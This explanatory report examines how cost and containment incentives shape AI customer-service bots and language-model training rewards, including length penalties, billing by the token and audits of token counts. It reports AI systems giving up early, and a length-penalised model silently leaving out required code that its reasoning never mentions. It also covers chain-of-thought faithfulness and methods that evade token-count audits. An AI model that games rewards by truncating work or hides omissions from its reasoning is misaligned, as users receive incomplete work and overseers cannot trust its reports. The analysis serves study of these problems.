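The new platform could hold more callers before turning any away, and simple requests no longer needed an employee. The Social Security Administration published its own account, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), on the day of the audit. Bisignano said the agency was serving more Americans "at significantly faster speeds than ever before".

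Automation was probably not the main cause of the shorter waits. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June 2025 to 7.5 in July, when the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees from its local offices to the phones each day. The auditors did not examine how this affected the local offices. Romig and O'Connor (2026) argue in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* that the reassignments slowed other work. They write for a left-leaning think tank and blame the government for cutting the agency's staff by 13 percent in a year. They also cite a Washington Post report that figures for total waiting time, which ranged from 45 minutes to two hours, were removed from the audit before publication.

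In July 2025 the agency removed most phone statistics from its performance page, including callback wait times, but still published the number of calls handled by automation. Bisignano told lawmakers that the wait times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. The agency was more open about its wish to automate calls than about how long people waited for staff.

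AARP made about 25 calls to the bot in a test it described as unscientific. When one caller asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot recommended the agency's website and told the caller to "feel free to hang up" if finished. The caller repeated the question, and the bot recommended the website again. A lawyer at a Philadelphia legal-aid group said the bot had disconnected some clients as if it had answered their questions, but she also thought it had improved dramatically since its launch. A former Social Security employee told KFF Health News that when he had an unusual question, the bot kept giving him stock answers to generic ones.

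These calls ended too early or went nowhere, but there is no evidence that anyone trained or instructed the bot to hold callers back. In the AARP test, it told people who could not apply online to say "agent". Former officials offered a simpler explanation for the failures, that the agency had tested such a bot under the previous administration and judged it unready, but the new leadership released it anyway. The agency's former chief information officer had wanted to clean up the policy information behind it first. A bot with 74 prepared answers will often give the wrong one, even if nobody wants it to obstruct callers.

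### What happens at companies

US regulators were worried about service bots before language models became common in them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* predicted that companies would have "strong financial incentives" to replace human support. The law firm Katten summarised the report's warning about "doom loops", in which customers go round in circles without reaching a person. Katten also cited the bureau's figure that 98 million people, or 37 percent of the US population, had used a bank's or other financial firm's chatbot in 2022. According to PBS, the bureau's director at the time told reporters that customers had complained of "getting stuck in circular arguments with a robot", though the complaints don't establish how often this happened.

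More recent surveys suggest that customers accept bots if they can still reach a person. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises companies on customer service, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March. Half said that generative AI made dealing with companies easier, and 87 percent considered it essential to be able to reach a person. In a later release warning companies against "containment traps", Gartner reported that only 27 percent would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. People do not always act as they tell surveys they will. But if most disappointed customers do avoid the bot afterwards, a company that looks only at repeat chats will miss many of the bot's failures.

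An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, provides firmer evidence. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 680,676 chats from 647 service workers in August 2024. The company randomly chose some workers to supervise an AI system that handled standard requests, while the others answered all chats themselves. The AI shortened chats and had little effect on how many customers came back about the same issue within seven days, but customers rated the chats eligible for AI substantially lower. A company that tracked only speed and repeat contacts would have judged the system a success. The ratings are also incomplete, since only 17 percent of chats received one.

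Workers could usually rescue a chat that the AI passed on because it could not solve the problem. They did less well, and put in less effort, when the AI passed a chat on because the customer was already frustrated. This comparison was not randomised, and angry customers may be harder to help whenever a person steps in, but it suggests that a bot can make a problem harder to solve by passing it on too late. Across all chats, including those that workers handled without AI, service became faster and its quality did not change materially.

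A containment target can also go together with better service. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support bot that T-Tech trained to answer questions about a referral programme. The team wanted its own model partly to control inference costs. Its stated aim was to raise the share of conversations closed without a human operator while keeping critical errors under 5 percent. It tracked repeat contacts separately because closing a conversation does not necessarily solve the customer's problem.

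In a randomised test with about 17,500 conversations in each group, the new bot closed 80.8 percent of its conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3 percent for the old one. The share of customers who got in touch again within 48 hours was 28.9 percent with the new bot and 34.1 percent with the old one. Professional reviewers found errors in 9.3 percent of the new bot's conversations and 25.9 percent of the old bot's. Reviewers probably would not have found so many fewer errors if the new bot had merely made customers give up.

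The team used the containment target to choose between finished versions of the bot, but did not include it directly in the reward formula. The reward mainly scored whether the records the bot had looked up supported its statements, and whether those statements covered what human operators had correctly told customers. The team picked the in-house model that closed the most conversations without staff. On an earlier set of test cases, that model addressed the customer's actual need 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 80.4 percent for a rival version that made more factual errors and answered less often. Customers were still better off with the chosen model than with the old bot.

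Companies can also misjudge how much work a bot has taken off their staff. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. According to the Finance Sector Union's account in Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*, the bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But staff reported that calls were rising, and the union's *WIN* describes managers offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones.

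The bank reversed the cuts in August. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It admitted a mistake about staffing but did not say the bot had served customers badly. The number of calls reaching staff can rise even when a bot handles thousands, because more people are calling or because some call again after the bot fails.

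### Paying for each solved case

A business could pay for a bot only when it solves a customer's problem, instead of rewarding it for keeping customers from staff, as containment does. Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells a bot called Fin on roughly these terms, charging $0.99 per "resolution". A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer indicates that the answer helped, and "assumed" if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for anything more.

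Intercom acknowledges that it charges when a frustrated customer leaves. It also charges for some customers who have asked for a person. If a business has set Intercom's bot, Fin, to collect information before passing the customer to staff, and the customer stops replying at that point, the case counts as resolved. Intercom does not charge when Fin detects frustration and hands the customer to staff, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

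Under these rules, Intercom earns $0.99 if Fin guesses at an answer and the customer leaves, but nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question and gets no reply. This gives Intercom a financial incentive to have Fin guess when a request is unclear, although the rules don't show that Fin guesses more than it should.

Intercom has removed part of the incentive to keep customers from staff. Since March 2026 it has also charged when Fin does part of a task and then passes the case to a person, if the business has set Fin up to do so. Intercom explains in *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) that full automation "isn't always appropriate". It also reports that Fin resolves 67 percent of conversations on average, a figure that depends on the same definition of a resolution.

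Customers who return through another channel are harder to detect. evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, pointed out on Intercom's user forum that someone who gives up on Fin and sends an email three days later starts a new case, and the original charge stands. The writer was considering selling a tool to detect this. One user, whose business has around 2,000 conversations a month, replied that a few audits had typically found only a handful counted as resolved while the customer was still struggling, and mostly blamed the customers. Another had occasionally seen the same thing and blamed the way Fin was set up. These are anecdotes from people who run the software, and their customers might judge the same conversations differently.

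Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, a guest article by CallMiner, argues for billing by use instead. A seller paid that way loses nothing when its bot passes a customer to staff, so the business can set the bot to hand over calls quickly. But the business then pays for every minute the bot wastes, and the seller has less reason to make it efficient. CallMiner sells tools for analysing customer conversations and has an interest in the debate.

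The definition of a solved case matters even more if the bot learns from it. Intercom has trained its own model by reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes", according to VentureBeat, and the company's site for Fin describes the goal as a bot that learns from every successful resolution. If assumed resolutions count as successes, the model gets the same reward when a customer quietly gives up as when it solves the problem. It could then learn to give answers that make people stop asking, without anyone at Intercom intending it. If only confirmed resolutions count, the model is rewarded only when a customer thanks it, which is a better sign of help but would leave out the many satisfied people who never reply.

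## Training rewards that penalise length

Some language model developers deliberately include brevity in the reward and publish the formula. Length penalties are therefore the clearest example of a cost target in model training.

Developers use length penalties mainly to shorten reasoning. A reasoning model works through a problem by writing a chain of thought before its final answer, and this text can run to thousands of tokens. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that under ordinary reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model used 50 tokens or 2,000.

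### Scoring correct answers by length

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, openly name cost as a motive. They write that even large technology companies may run at a loss if matching a competitor's product makes inference too expensive. They also mention faster replies and lower carbon emissions.

In their method, the model writes eight answers to each maths problem, and a program checks the final result of each against the known solution. The program then takes the correct answers and works out the mean μ and standard deviation s of their lengths. An answer of L tokens scores

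accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)), where z = (L − μ)/s.

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the program computes μ and s separately for each problem, the penalty is no larger for a hard problem that needs thousands of tokens than for an easy one.

Suppose four answers are correct and have 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens. Their mean length is 700 tokens and the standard deviation is about 224, so their z-scores are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With α = 0.4, they score about 0.92, 0.84, 0.76 and 0.68. No correct answer can score below 0.6, and a wrong answer scores 0 however short it is.

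Training then compares each score with the average score of the other answers to the same problem and makes the better answers more likely. If the remaining four of the eight answers are wrong, the 1,000-token answer still scores far above the average of the others, about 0.36, so training makes it more likely. If all eight are correct, with two of each length, the average of the others is about 0.82, and training makes the 1,000-token answer less likely even though it is correct. The pressure to be brief is strongest on problems the model already solves reliably.

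Arora and Zanette trained two small reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 3,200 problems. These are the results for the larger one, with 7 billion parameters, on a set of school problems (GSM8K) and a harder set (MATH500):

| Training | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K correct | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,626 | 92.6% | 4,044 | 93.3% |
| α = 0 | 1,346 | 93.6% | 3,340 | 92.7% |
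| α = 0.1 | 813 | 91.7% | 2,824 | 92.1% |
| α = 0.2 | 249 | 88.9% | 1,978 | 88.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 106 | 82.3% | 1,719 | 83.3% |

With a mild length penalty (α = 0.1), the model used 30 percent fewer tokens on MATH500 than before training and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. At α = 0.4 it used 57 percent fewer, but its share of wrong answers rose from 6.7 to 16.7 percent. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, α = 0.2 cut the average length from about 13,200 tokens to 9,200 and lowered accuracy from 55.7 to 53.3 percent. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so this small drop in accuracy is weak evidence of a real decline.

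The penalty can reduce accuracy even though every correct answer outscores every wrong one. Arora and Zanette prove that accuracy stays intact in an idealised setting, where the model can choose freely among all possible answers and a short correct one is always as easy to produce as a long one. In practice, the model often finds the answer by writing out its reasoning. Suppose that it is right 95 percent of the time with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 85 percent of the time with 400. With the scores above, the longer reasoning earns an average of 0.95 × 0.68 = 0.65 and the shorter earns 0.85 × 0.92 = 0.78. Training would therefore favour the shorter reasoning, though it is wrong three times as often.

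Better training may avoid some of this. Arora and Zanette suspect that at α = 0.4 the answers shrank too fast for the model to adapt. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), working at the chipmaker Nvidia, make a similar argument in *DLER*. They used the simplest penalty, cutting off answers at a fixed limit, but changed other parts of the training procedure. Output fell by over 70 percent, and accuracy was higher than with earlier methods. They blame the usual loss of accuracy on poor optimisation rather than the simplicity of the penalty.

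A length penalty removes different things depending on what the grader checks. If a program tests a piece of code and a missing function makes the test fail, the model gets no reward for leaving the function out. If a maths grader checks only the final number, a correct number alone scores higher than the same number with an explanation. Omitting the explanation doesn't lower a benchmark score, but a student who had asked how to solve the problem would miss most of what they wanted. Employees in the multitask model similarly shift their effort away from work that isn't measured.

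### Penalties that reward giving up

Arora and Zanette penalise length only in correct answers. The simpler reward M − kL, quality minus a penalty for every token, also penalises length in wrong answers, which can teach a model to give up. If k is 0.0004 and the model solves a hard problem 30 percent of the time by thinking for 1,000 tokens, its average reward for trying is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. A wrong guess of 50 tokens gets −0.02, so training favours the guess, and the reward directly produces premature closure.

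*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same "perverse incentive" in a system where a controller decides when a separate reasoning model should stop. A simple penalty for going over budget would lead the controller to stop the reasoning on unsolved questions. *PACE* (2026) includes a comparison run with a sigmoid penalty much like Arora and Zanette's, except that it standardised length over all answers rather than only the correct ones. Training accuracy in that run collapsed after about 150 steps.

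The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that produces search queries, notes that an output may be short because the user's intent was obvious, or because the model guessed a popular query without regard to the input. A developer who tracks only average length could miss the difference.

Most remedies make the penalty depend on success. *HMPO* (2026) multiplies an accuracy score by a brevity score, so a short wrong answer earns no reward. *FrogNano* (2026), on a small coding agent, applies no length penalty to the first N tokens. A longer successful run, of n tokens in total, earns a reward of 1 − α ln(n/N), so each doubling of length beyond N lowers the reward by the same amount. Every failed run earns zero. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes one that adjusts the penalty during training according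 to the model's accuracy.

The controller in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering* has a stronger safeguard. It loses points for a wrong answer if it has left much of its budget unused, which discourages it from stopping early on unsolved questions. A provider worried about its assistant stopping too early could do the same, provided it can tell which questions remain unsolved.

Even a well-designed reward can set the length limit too low. The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) describes training a robot-control model with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The tightest limit substantially damaged complex reasoning. The developers chose the loosest, which improved results with only moderately longer outputs.

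All these remedies need a reliable test of success, which is seldom available in ordinary conversation. *Behavior Rewards*, a glossary entry on training, notes that a developer can test whether code compiles but not whether a model gave up too early or asked a question at the right moment. Developers usually have another model judge these behaviours against a written description of good behaviour. Because the judge's score is inexact while the length penalty is exact, it may be easier for the model to gain points by cutting tokens than by helping more.

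There is little direct evidence on how length penalties affect open-ended writing. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes a length penalty that improved accuracy and efficiency when a model gave yes-or-no verdicts on stories. The researchers suspected that the right balance would be harder to find in long-form writing, but did not test this.

### Side effects outside mathematics

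In early 2026, two researchers looked for side effects of Arora and Zanette's formula. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, on 2,400 of the same maths problems, and examined models from the original experiments. The strongest penalty cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15 percent of its original length. With α = 0.4, the model stayed about as accurate as before on competition problems.

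The trained model did worse at a tedious proofreading task. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a 2,500-token text with one misspelt word and asked how many spelling errors it contained. Before training, the model checked the text word by word and answered correctly in 94 of 100 attempts. After training with α = 0.4, it answered correctly in 84. In half of the failures, it had considered whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors. When the researchers told it to go step by step, it returned to checking each word. The difference in accuracy is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Because the researchers compared the trained model with the untrained one, it is unclear how much of the decline came from the length penalty and how much from further training on maths.

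A coding test showed a stranger shortcut. The researchers gave the model a class, a block of code containing many functions, and asked it to move one function out and return the complete working code. The most heavily penalised model moved the function correctly, but on two of the tasks it often stopped copying just before the function's original position. It left out all the code after that point, none of which needed editing. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later function did need editing, the model included that function and its results recovered.

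The researchers regard this as a mild form of laziness, because the model did the part that required thought. A programmer might consider it more serious, because the request was for the full code and pasting the reply over the original file would delete working functions. The model's chain of thought did not mention the omission either, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

The penalty also changed how the models refused. Given 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception, all three models tested gave more curt refusals and fewer refusals with an explanation, while the overall refusal rate barely changed. Refusing a fraudster curtly does little harm, but this is slight evidence that training for brevity on maths can make a model less forthcoming elsewhere.

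In ordinary chat the researchers found no such change. They gave 100 real requests to two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained with the penalty and one without, and had another model compare the replies. The two versions were about equally prone to invented facts, confusion, a hostile tone, and giving too much or too little information. But each test ended after one reply, so it could not show whether the penalty made replies to follow-up questions less patient. All the models were also small, and the penalty applied only to maths. A provider that penalised length in conversation itself could get a larger effect.

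The most surprising result was that the more a model's answers had shrunk, the more faithful its chain of thought was, meaning that it more often revealed what had actually led to the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and counted how often models that switched to the hinted option gave the hint as a reason. Shorter answers were more faithful to begin with, but the researchers estimate that this explains less than half of the increase under the strongest penalty. They have no convincing explanation for the rest.

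Earlier work on the same formula found that faithfulness fell. Its measure was a search of the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so a model counted as faithful even if it mentioned the hint only to dismiss it. In the new experiment, a model had to rely on the hint openly to count as faithful. When the researchers applied the older measure to the older models, they largely reproduced the older result, so the difference between the findings comes mostly from the measures. A length penalty does not seem to make reasoning less honest in general, but the omissions in the coding test show that a model that is more faithful by the new measure can still take shortcuts that its reasoning does not reveal.

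### Length rewards at Moonshot and Cursor

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi assistant, has used length rewards in several generations of its models. Arora and Zanette mention one in the training of Kimi k1.5, from early 2025. For the next generation, the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a token limit for each answer that varied by type of task. During training, Moonshot cut off answers that exceeded the limit and penalised them.

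The report explicitly cites cost as the reason for the length limit. Longer answers can help with complex reasoning, according to the report, but the benefits "often do not justify its inference cost in non-reasoning domains". The limit applied throughout reinforcement learning, including to creative writing and open-ended questions, where the model judged its own replies against written criteria because there was no answer key. Of the documented cases, this is the closest to a cost target being applied to conversation.

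The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for staying within a token budget, intended "to optimize resource consumption". It also reports that models trained under rigid limits often could not use more tokens when later allowed them, and fell back on truncated reasoning. Moonshot calls this length overfitting. A user could not fix it by choosing a higher reasoning effort, because the habit would be part of the model.

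Moonshot uses a method called Toggle, which alternates between two phases of training. It sets a length budget for each problem, based on the lengths of correct answers at the start of training. In one phase, a correct answer that exceeds the budget earns no reward, but only on problems the model already solves often enough. In the other phase, the only limit is the model's maximum length.

Toggle cut output by 25 to 30 percent in tests on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with a negligible effect on benchmark scores. Much of the lost output was repeated checking and mechanical calculation. This is good evidence that the reward changed the model's behaviour. But the benchmark questions mostly have definite answers, so the scores are a poor measure of whether people found the replies less complete.

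Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, gives a different reason. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) presents the length penalty as part of a good experience for developers, who care about the time and resources a model takes to answer. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 and trained it further with a penalty of

((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)).

Here x is a weighted total of the model's effort, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The total includes the tokens in the model's thinking, its tool calls, their results and its final message, as well as the number of tool calls and turns. Unlike a penalty on reasoning alone, this one applies directly to the length of the text that the user reads.

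The penalty rises steeply at first and then more slowly. With the invented values k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundredth adds only 0.10. Cursor wants the model to handle easy requests quickly and spend longer on hard ones, where one more step hardly matters to someone already waiting. One benefit of the penalty was that the model learned to make several tool calls at once.

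Cursor also rewards good communication and coding style, and penalises the model for writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The last penalty directly discourages one form of premature closure. During training, Cursor noticed that the model had begun to leave long chains of thought in code comments. It adds further rewards to discourage this sort of behaviour, but does not say whether the length penalty caused the long comments.

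A faster reply is also cheaper to serve, and Cursor advertises Composer 2's low serving cost. Cursor could use much the same formula whether it cared more about its customers' time or its own costs. Its stated reason may well be sincere, since programmers dislike waiting. It matters more to users whether the other rewards are strong enough to keep the model from leaving out things they need.

Both companies disclosed the cost target by publishing their methods, but a technical report written for specialists does little to inform someone who opens a chat app. Users are in a much better position with *INTELLECT-2* (2025), an open reasoning model, because they can set a thinking budget themselves. Its developers put a target length in each training prompt and subtracted from the reward α times the difference between the target and the actual length. The RecGPT report warns that rewarding an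 exact length can lead a model to fill the space with repetition, but the user still chooses the length.

Moonshot's and Cursor's reports don't show what other providers do. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens, but this could reflect either a length penalty or a model that makes fewer mistakes.

### Rewards for whole conversations

A reward based on a single reply does not account for what the user has to do next. Suppose a request is ambiguous, and the assistant would be right 40 percent of the time if it guessed and 90 percent of the time if it asked a question first. If the grader checks only the next reply for a correct solution, guessing scores 0.4 on average and asking scores 0, because a question contains no solution. Training would therefore discourage asking even if tokens were free.

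Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to take the rest of the conversation into account. During training, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation from each possible reply. The reward for the reply is the average score of these conversations, where each one scores

task success + engagement − min(λT, 1).

T is the number of tokens in the conversation, λ is the penalty per token, and another model rates engagement from 0 to 1. In the example, suppose λ is 0.0005 and asking the question adds 200 tokens. Ignoring engagement, asking then gets a reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0.4 for guessing. The advantage of asking would grow if a wrong guess led to a long correction.

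Unlike Moonshot's, this token penalty is meant to spare users unnecessary reading and writing, so Wu and colleagues count the user's words too. They also cap the penalty at 1, so in a task marked right or wrong, a very long conversation can at most cancel the point for solving the problem. This limits how much the model could gain by giving up.

They started from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tested it with simulated users on editing documents, writing code and solving maths problems. One version of the trained model asked more of users but wrote less itself. On maths, its success rate rose from 11 to 16.5 percent, while its output per conversation fell from 3,400 tokens to 2,370. On coding, its success rate rose from 9.3 to 13 percent and its output fell from 1,590 tokens to 1,310.

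They also had 201 people write a document with either the new model, the original, or the original with instructions to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the new model than with the original, and people took 10.4 percent less time. People took longest with the version given instructions. It often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it repeated the same ones "over and over".

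One example shows why the choice of reward matters. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model's function also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, without asking whether the user wanted this. The new model first asked about the user's preferences. A helpfulness judge given only these replies preferred the original model's because it looked more complete. A correctness test scored both replies zero, since the original model's was wrong and the new model's contained no solution yet. Only the reward that accounted for the next two or three turns strongly favoured the question.

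Wu and colleagues also found that, across the whole document-editing task, scoring replies by their effect on later turns produced better documents, fewer tokens and more interaction than scoring each reply on its own. This held even when the single-reply score included the same terms for efficiency and engagement. Judging replies one at a time therefore probably discourages clarifying questions, with or without a cost term. If an assistant guesses when it should have asked, that is poor evidence of a cost objective.

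The new model asked for clarification more often than the original, even when the question was clear. On a separate set of questions, some ambiguous and some clear, it asked in 53 percent of the ambiguous cases, compared with 16 percent for the original and 15 percent for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time. It also asked in about 28 percent of the clear cases, compared with 10 percent for the original. Some people would find the unnecessary questions tiresome and might leave. The user study could not detect this, because every participant had to stay for at least eight turns.

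## Long answers, human preference and billing by the token

Developers need length penalties partly because reinforcement learning tends to make answers longer. A provider that bills by the token earns more from long answers, so a wordy assistant can seem designed to increase the bill. The rival explanation is that people who compare answers tend to prefer the longer one, and that training exaggerates this preference.

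### How a small preference becomes a habit

*Elongation*, a short online explainer, attributes long answers partly to the comparisons that reward models learn from. People prefer the longer answer slightly more often, so the reward model starts to give higher scores for length itself.

An invented example shows how a slight bias towards longer answers can grow. Developers commonly fit a reward model so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Suppose the two are equally good but A is 100 tokens longer, and people choose it 55 percent of the time. To match their choices, the reward model must score A about 0.2 points higher. If this bonus grows in proportion to length, 500 extra tokens add a point, as much as an improvement that 73 percent of people would prefer. Adding words is usually easier than improving an answer, so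 training favours longer answers. In practice the bonus may level off, and developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments that established the bias towards longer answers. In 2023 Shen and colleagues showed that an ordinary reward model can learn to score longer responses higher even when the extra text does not help. The same year, Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two comparable answers when used in place of human judges. Developers were using such judges to rank models, so wordy models gained an advantage. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues estimated the effect of length and subtracted it, which brought the automatic ranking closer to one based on people's votes.

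Chiang and Lee (2024) tested models on maths-style questions that already contained the answers. Models trained on human preferences still wrote out long calculations, which often introduced errors. When GPT-4 acted as a judge, it systematically preferred long answers, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right.

Some of the preference for length is reasonable. Hu and colleagues (2024) argued that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people preferred short answers to simple questions. A reward model that learns to favour length on hard questions may also favour it on easy ones, where people would not.

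Answers can grow longer even without a judge that prefers length. When a program checks only the final result, a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to get it right, so reasoning grows. Models also seem to write more when they are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that on some tasks GPT-4 was needlessly wordy about half the time, even when told to be concise, and that wordy answers were often less accurate.

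### How much longer than necessary

Borisov and colleagues built a test called YapBench from 304 English prompts that need only a short answer: 60 empty or unclear messages, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest adequate answer, such as "Jupiter" for the largest planet in the solar system, and counted how many extra characters a model wrote. A model's score is the average of its median excess in the three categories.

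The benchmark covered 76 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2023, was the most concise, scoring 23 extra characters to GPT-4's 51 and GPT-5.2's 87. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation was 0.21, so release date accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation. A version of Kimi K2 was the second most concise, with 45. Moonshot had limited the length of that model's answers during training, which fits the result, although the benchmark cannot establish the cause.

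The same model can be terse in one situation and wordy in another. GPT-5.2 typically added about 20 characters to a line of code and 50 to a fact, but 190 to its reply to an unclear message, where a brief question would have been enough. YapBench treats all added text as excess, even text a user might welcome, so its scores measure length more directly than annoyance.

Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, tested 12 models on five datasets and found that replies were often substantially longer than necessary. They sorted the content into six kinds of information and found that models often added redundant or additional material to the minimal answer. Simple prompts that asked for shorter replies or limited their content saved 25 to 60 percent of the energy while preserving quality. A provider could therefore cut its costs substantially without retraining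 its model.

### Charging for tokens that the buyer cannot count

A provider paid by the token can increase its revenue without making the visible answer longer. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways a provider could do this, by reporting more tokens than the model produced or by padding the model's hidden reasoning with worthless text. OpenAI tells customers that it bills for reasoning tokens they cannot see, in documentation quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). According to *CoIn* (2025), reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by ten to one or more. At ten to one, about 91 percent of the charge for output is for text the buyer cannot inspect.

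Even a fully visible answer leaves room for overcharging, because the same text can correspond to different sequences of tokens. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, while the provider reports four. If the price is p per token and computing costs c per token, the provider's profit on a reply is

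p × (tokens reported) − c × (tokens generated) − (cost of preparing the report).

Falsely reporting an extra token raises the provider's revenue without changing the cost of generating the reply. If the false report costs nothing to prepare, the full price of that token is profit. Competition can make the problem worse. A dishonest provider could advertise half its rival's price per token, report twice as many tokens and earn as much from each reply as the rival does, while attracting more customers.

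Buyers could demand evidence that the model might plausibly have chosen the reported tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible report is then computationally intractable in general, but a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. With a simple shortcut, the researchers could overcharge for a small Llama model's replies by up to 11.2 percent under a loose standard of plausibility and up to 0.28 percent under a strict one. They used a setting that makes the model's word choice unusually varied, which makes overcharging easier.

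These demonstrations show what a provider could do. A provider that reported a false token count would breach its contract and risk its reputation. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that companies in other industries have cheated when the incentive was strong, and that many small sellers of AI services have little reputation to lose.

### When honest reporting pays

To remove the incentive to misreport, the price must depend on the text and not on how the provider divides it into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, if the bill is a sum of prices for individual tokens, the provider must charge by the character. A provider could report "Damascus" as eight one-letter tokens, so the word must cost the same as its eight letters combined.

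A provider could switch to charging by the character without changing its average revenue. If it charges $40 per million tokens and its replies average four characters per token, the new price would be $10 per million characters. Its profit would vary more from one reply to the next, and text in languages with fewer characters per token could lose money. In a test with the small Llama model and an original margin of 20 percent, about 92 percent of replies remained profitable. But the researchers acknowledge that this would not stop a provider from making its model wordier.

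An independent audit could catch providers that overreport tokens without changing how they charge. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* describes an auditor with access to the model's token probabilities, who estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for a given text. The auditor starts with a suspicion score of 1 and, after each reply, multiplies it by 1 + λE, where E is the reported count minus the estimate and λ sets how much weight the evidence gets. The auditor flags the provider when the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of accusing an honest one below 5 percent. In experiments, the method caught dishonest providers within about 70 replies.

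Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, found ways around this audit and two others. They mixed over-reports with under-reports, which inflated the token count by a net 51 percent without triggering the statistical test. Against CoIn, which checks whether hidden reasoning is relevant to the answer, they achieved average inflation of 1,469 percent. At that rate, a $100 bill becomes $1,569. They conclude that a sound audit needs evidence the provider does not control, such as a third party's rerun of the request.

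Auctions could address excess computation as well as false token counts. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) finds that competing providers end up selling more computation than is best for providers and users together, and that an auction can correct this.

Like *Test-Time Compute Games*, *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes making providers bid for users' queries. The cheapest provider that meets a quality threshold wins, and its profit per query approaches the gap between its own average cost and the runner-up's. If those costs are 2 and 3 cents, the winner makes 1 cent, and padding that costs half a cent would halve its profit. Users might pay more or less than they do now, depending on the task and the competition.

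### Looking for padded answers

A provider can also report every token accurately but secretly make the model write more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this on four open models in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*. Each method made answers to multiple-choice questions at least ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points overall. A fixed hidden instruction was enough to lengthen answers this much, and another model judged 97 percent of the resulting answers natural.

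Chen and colleagues then looked for signs of padding in 15 third-party services that sold access to GPT models. They sent each service 20 questions twice, once as written and once with a request to show the reasoning step by step. The request normally makes an answer much longer, but it has less effect if something has already lengthened the answer. Seven of the 15 services showed this weaker effect.

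The false-alarm rate in controlled tests averaged under 2 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain seven flagged services. But the researchers had calibrated the test on open models, and all seven services advertised newer GPT models, while the four selling GPT-4o mini all scored zero. Newer models may set out more reasoning unprompted, so the request would add less. That cannot easily explain every result, because of two services advertising the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, one scored 3, enough to be flagged, and the other scored 0. They might have used different settings or instructions. Chen and colleagues say the results do not prove that any service padded its answers deliberately.

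### How a user's tone changes the bill

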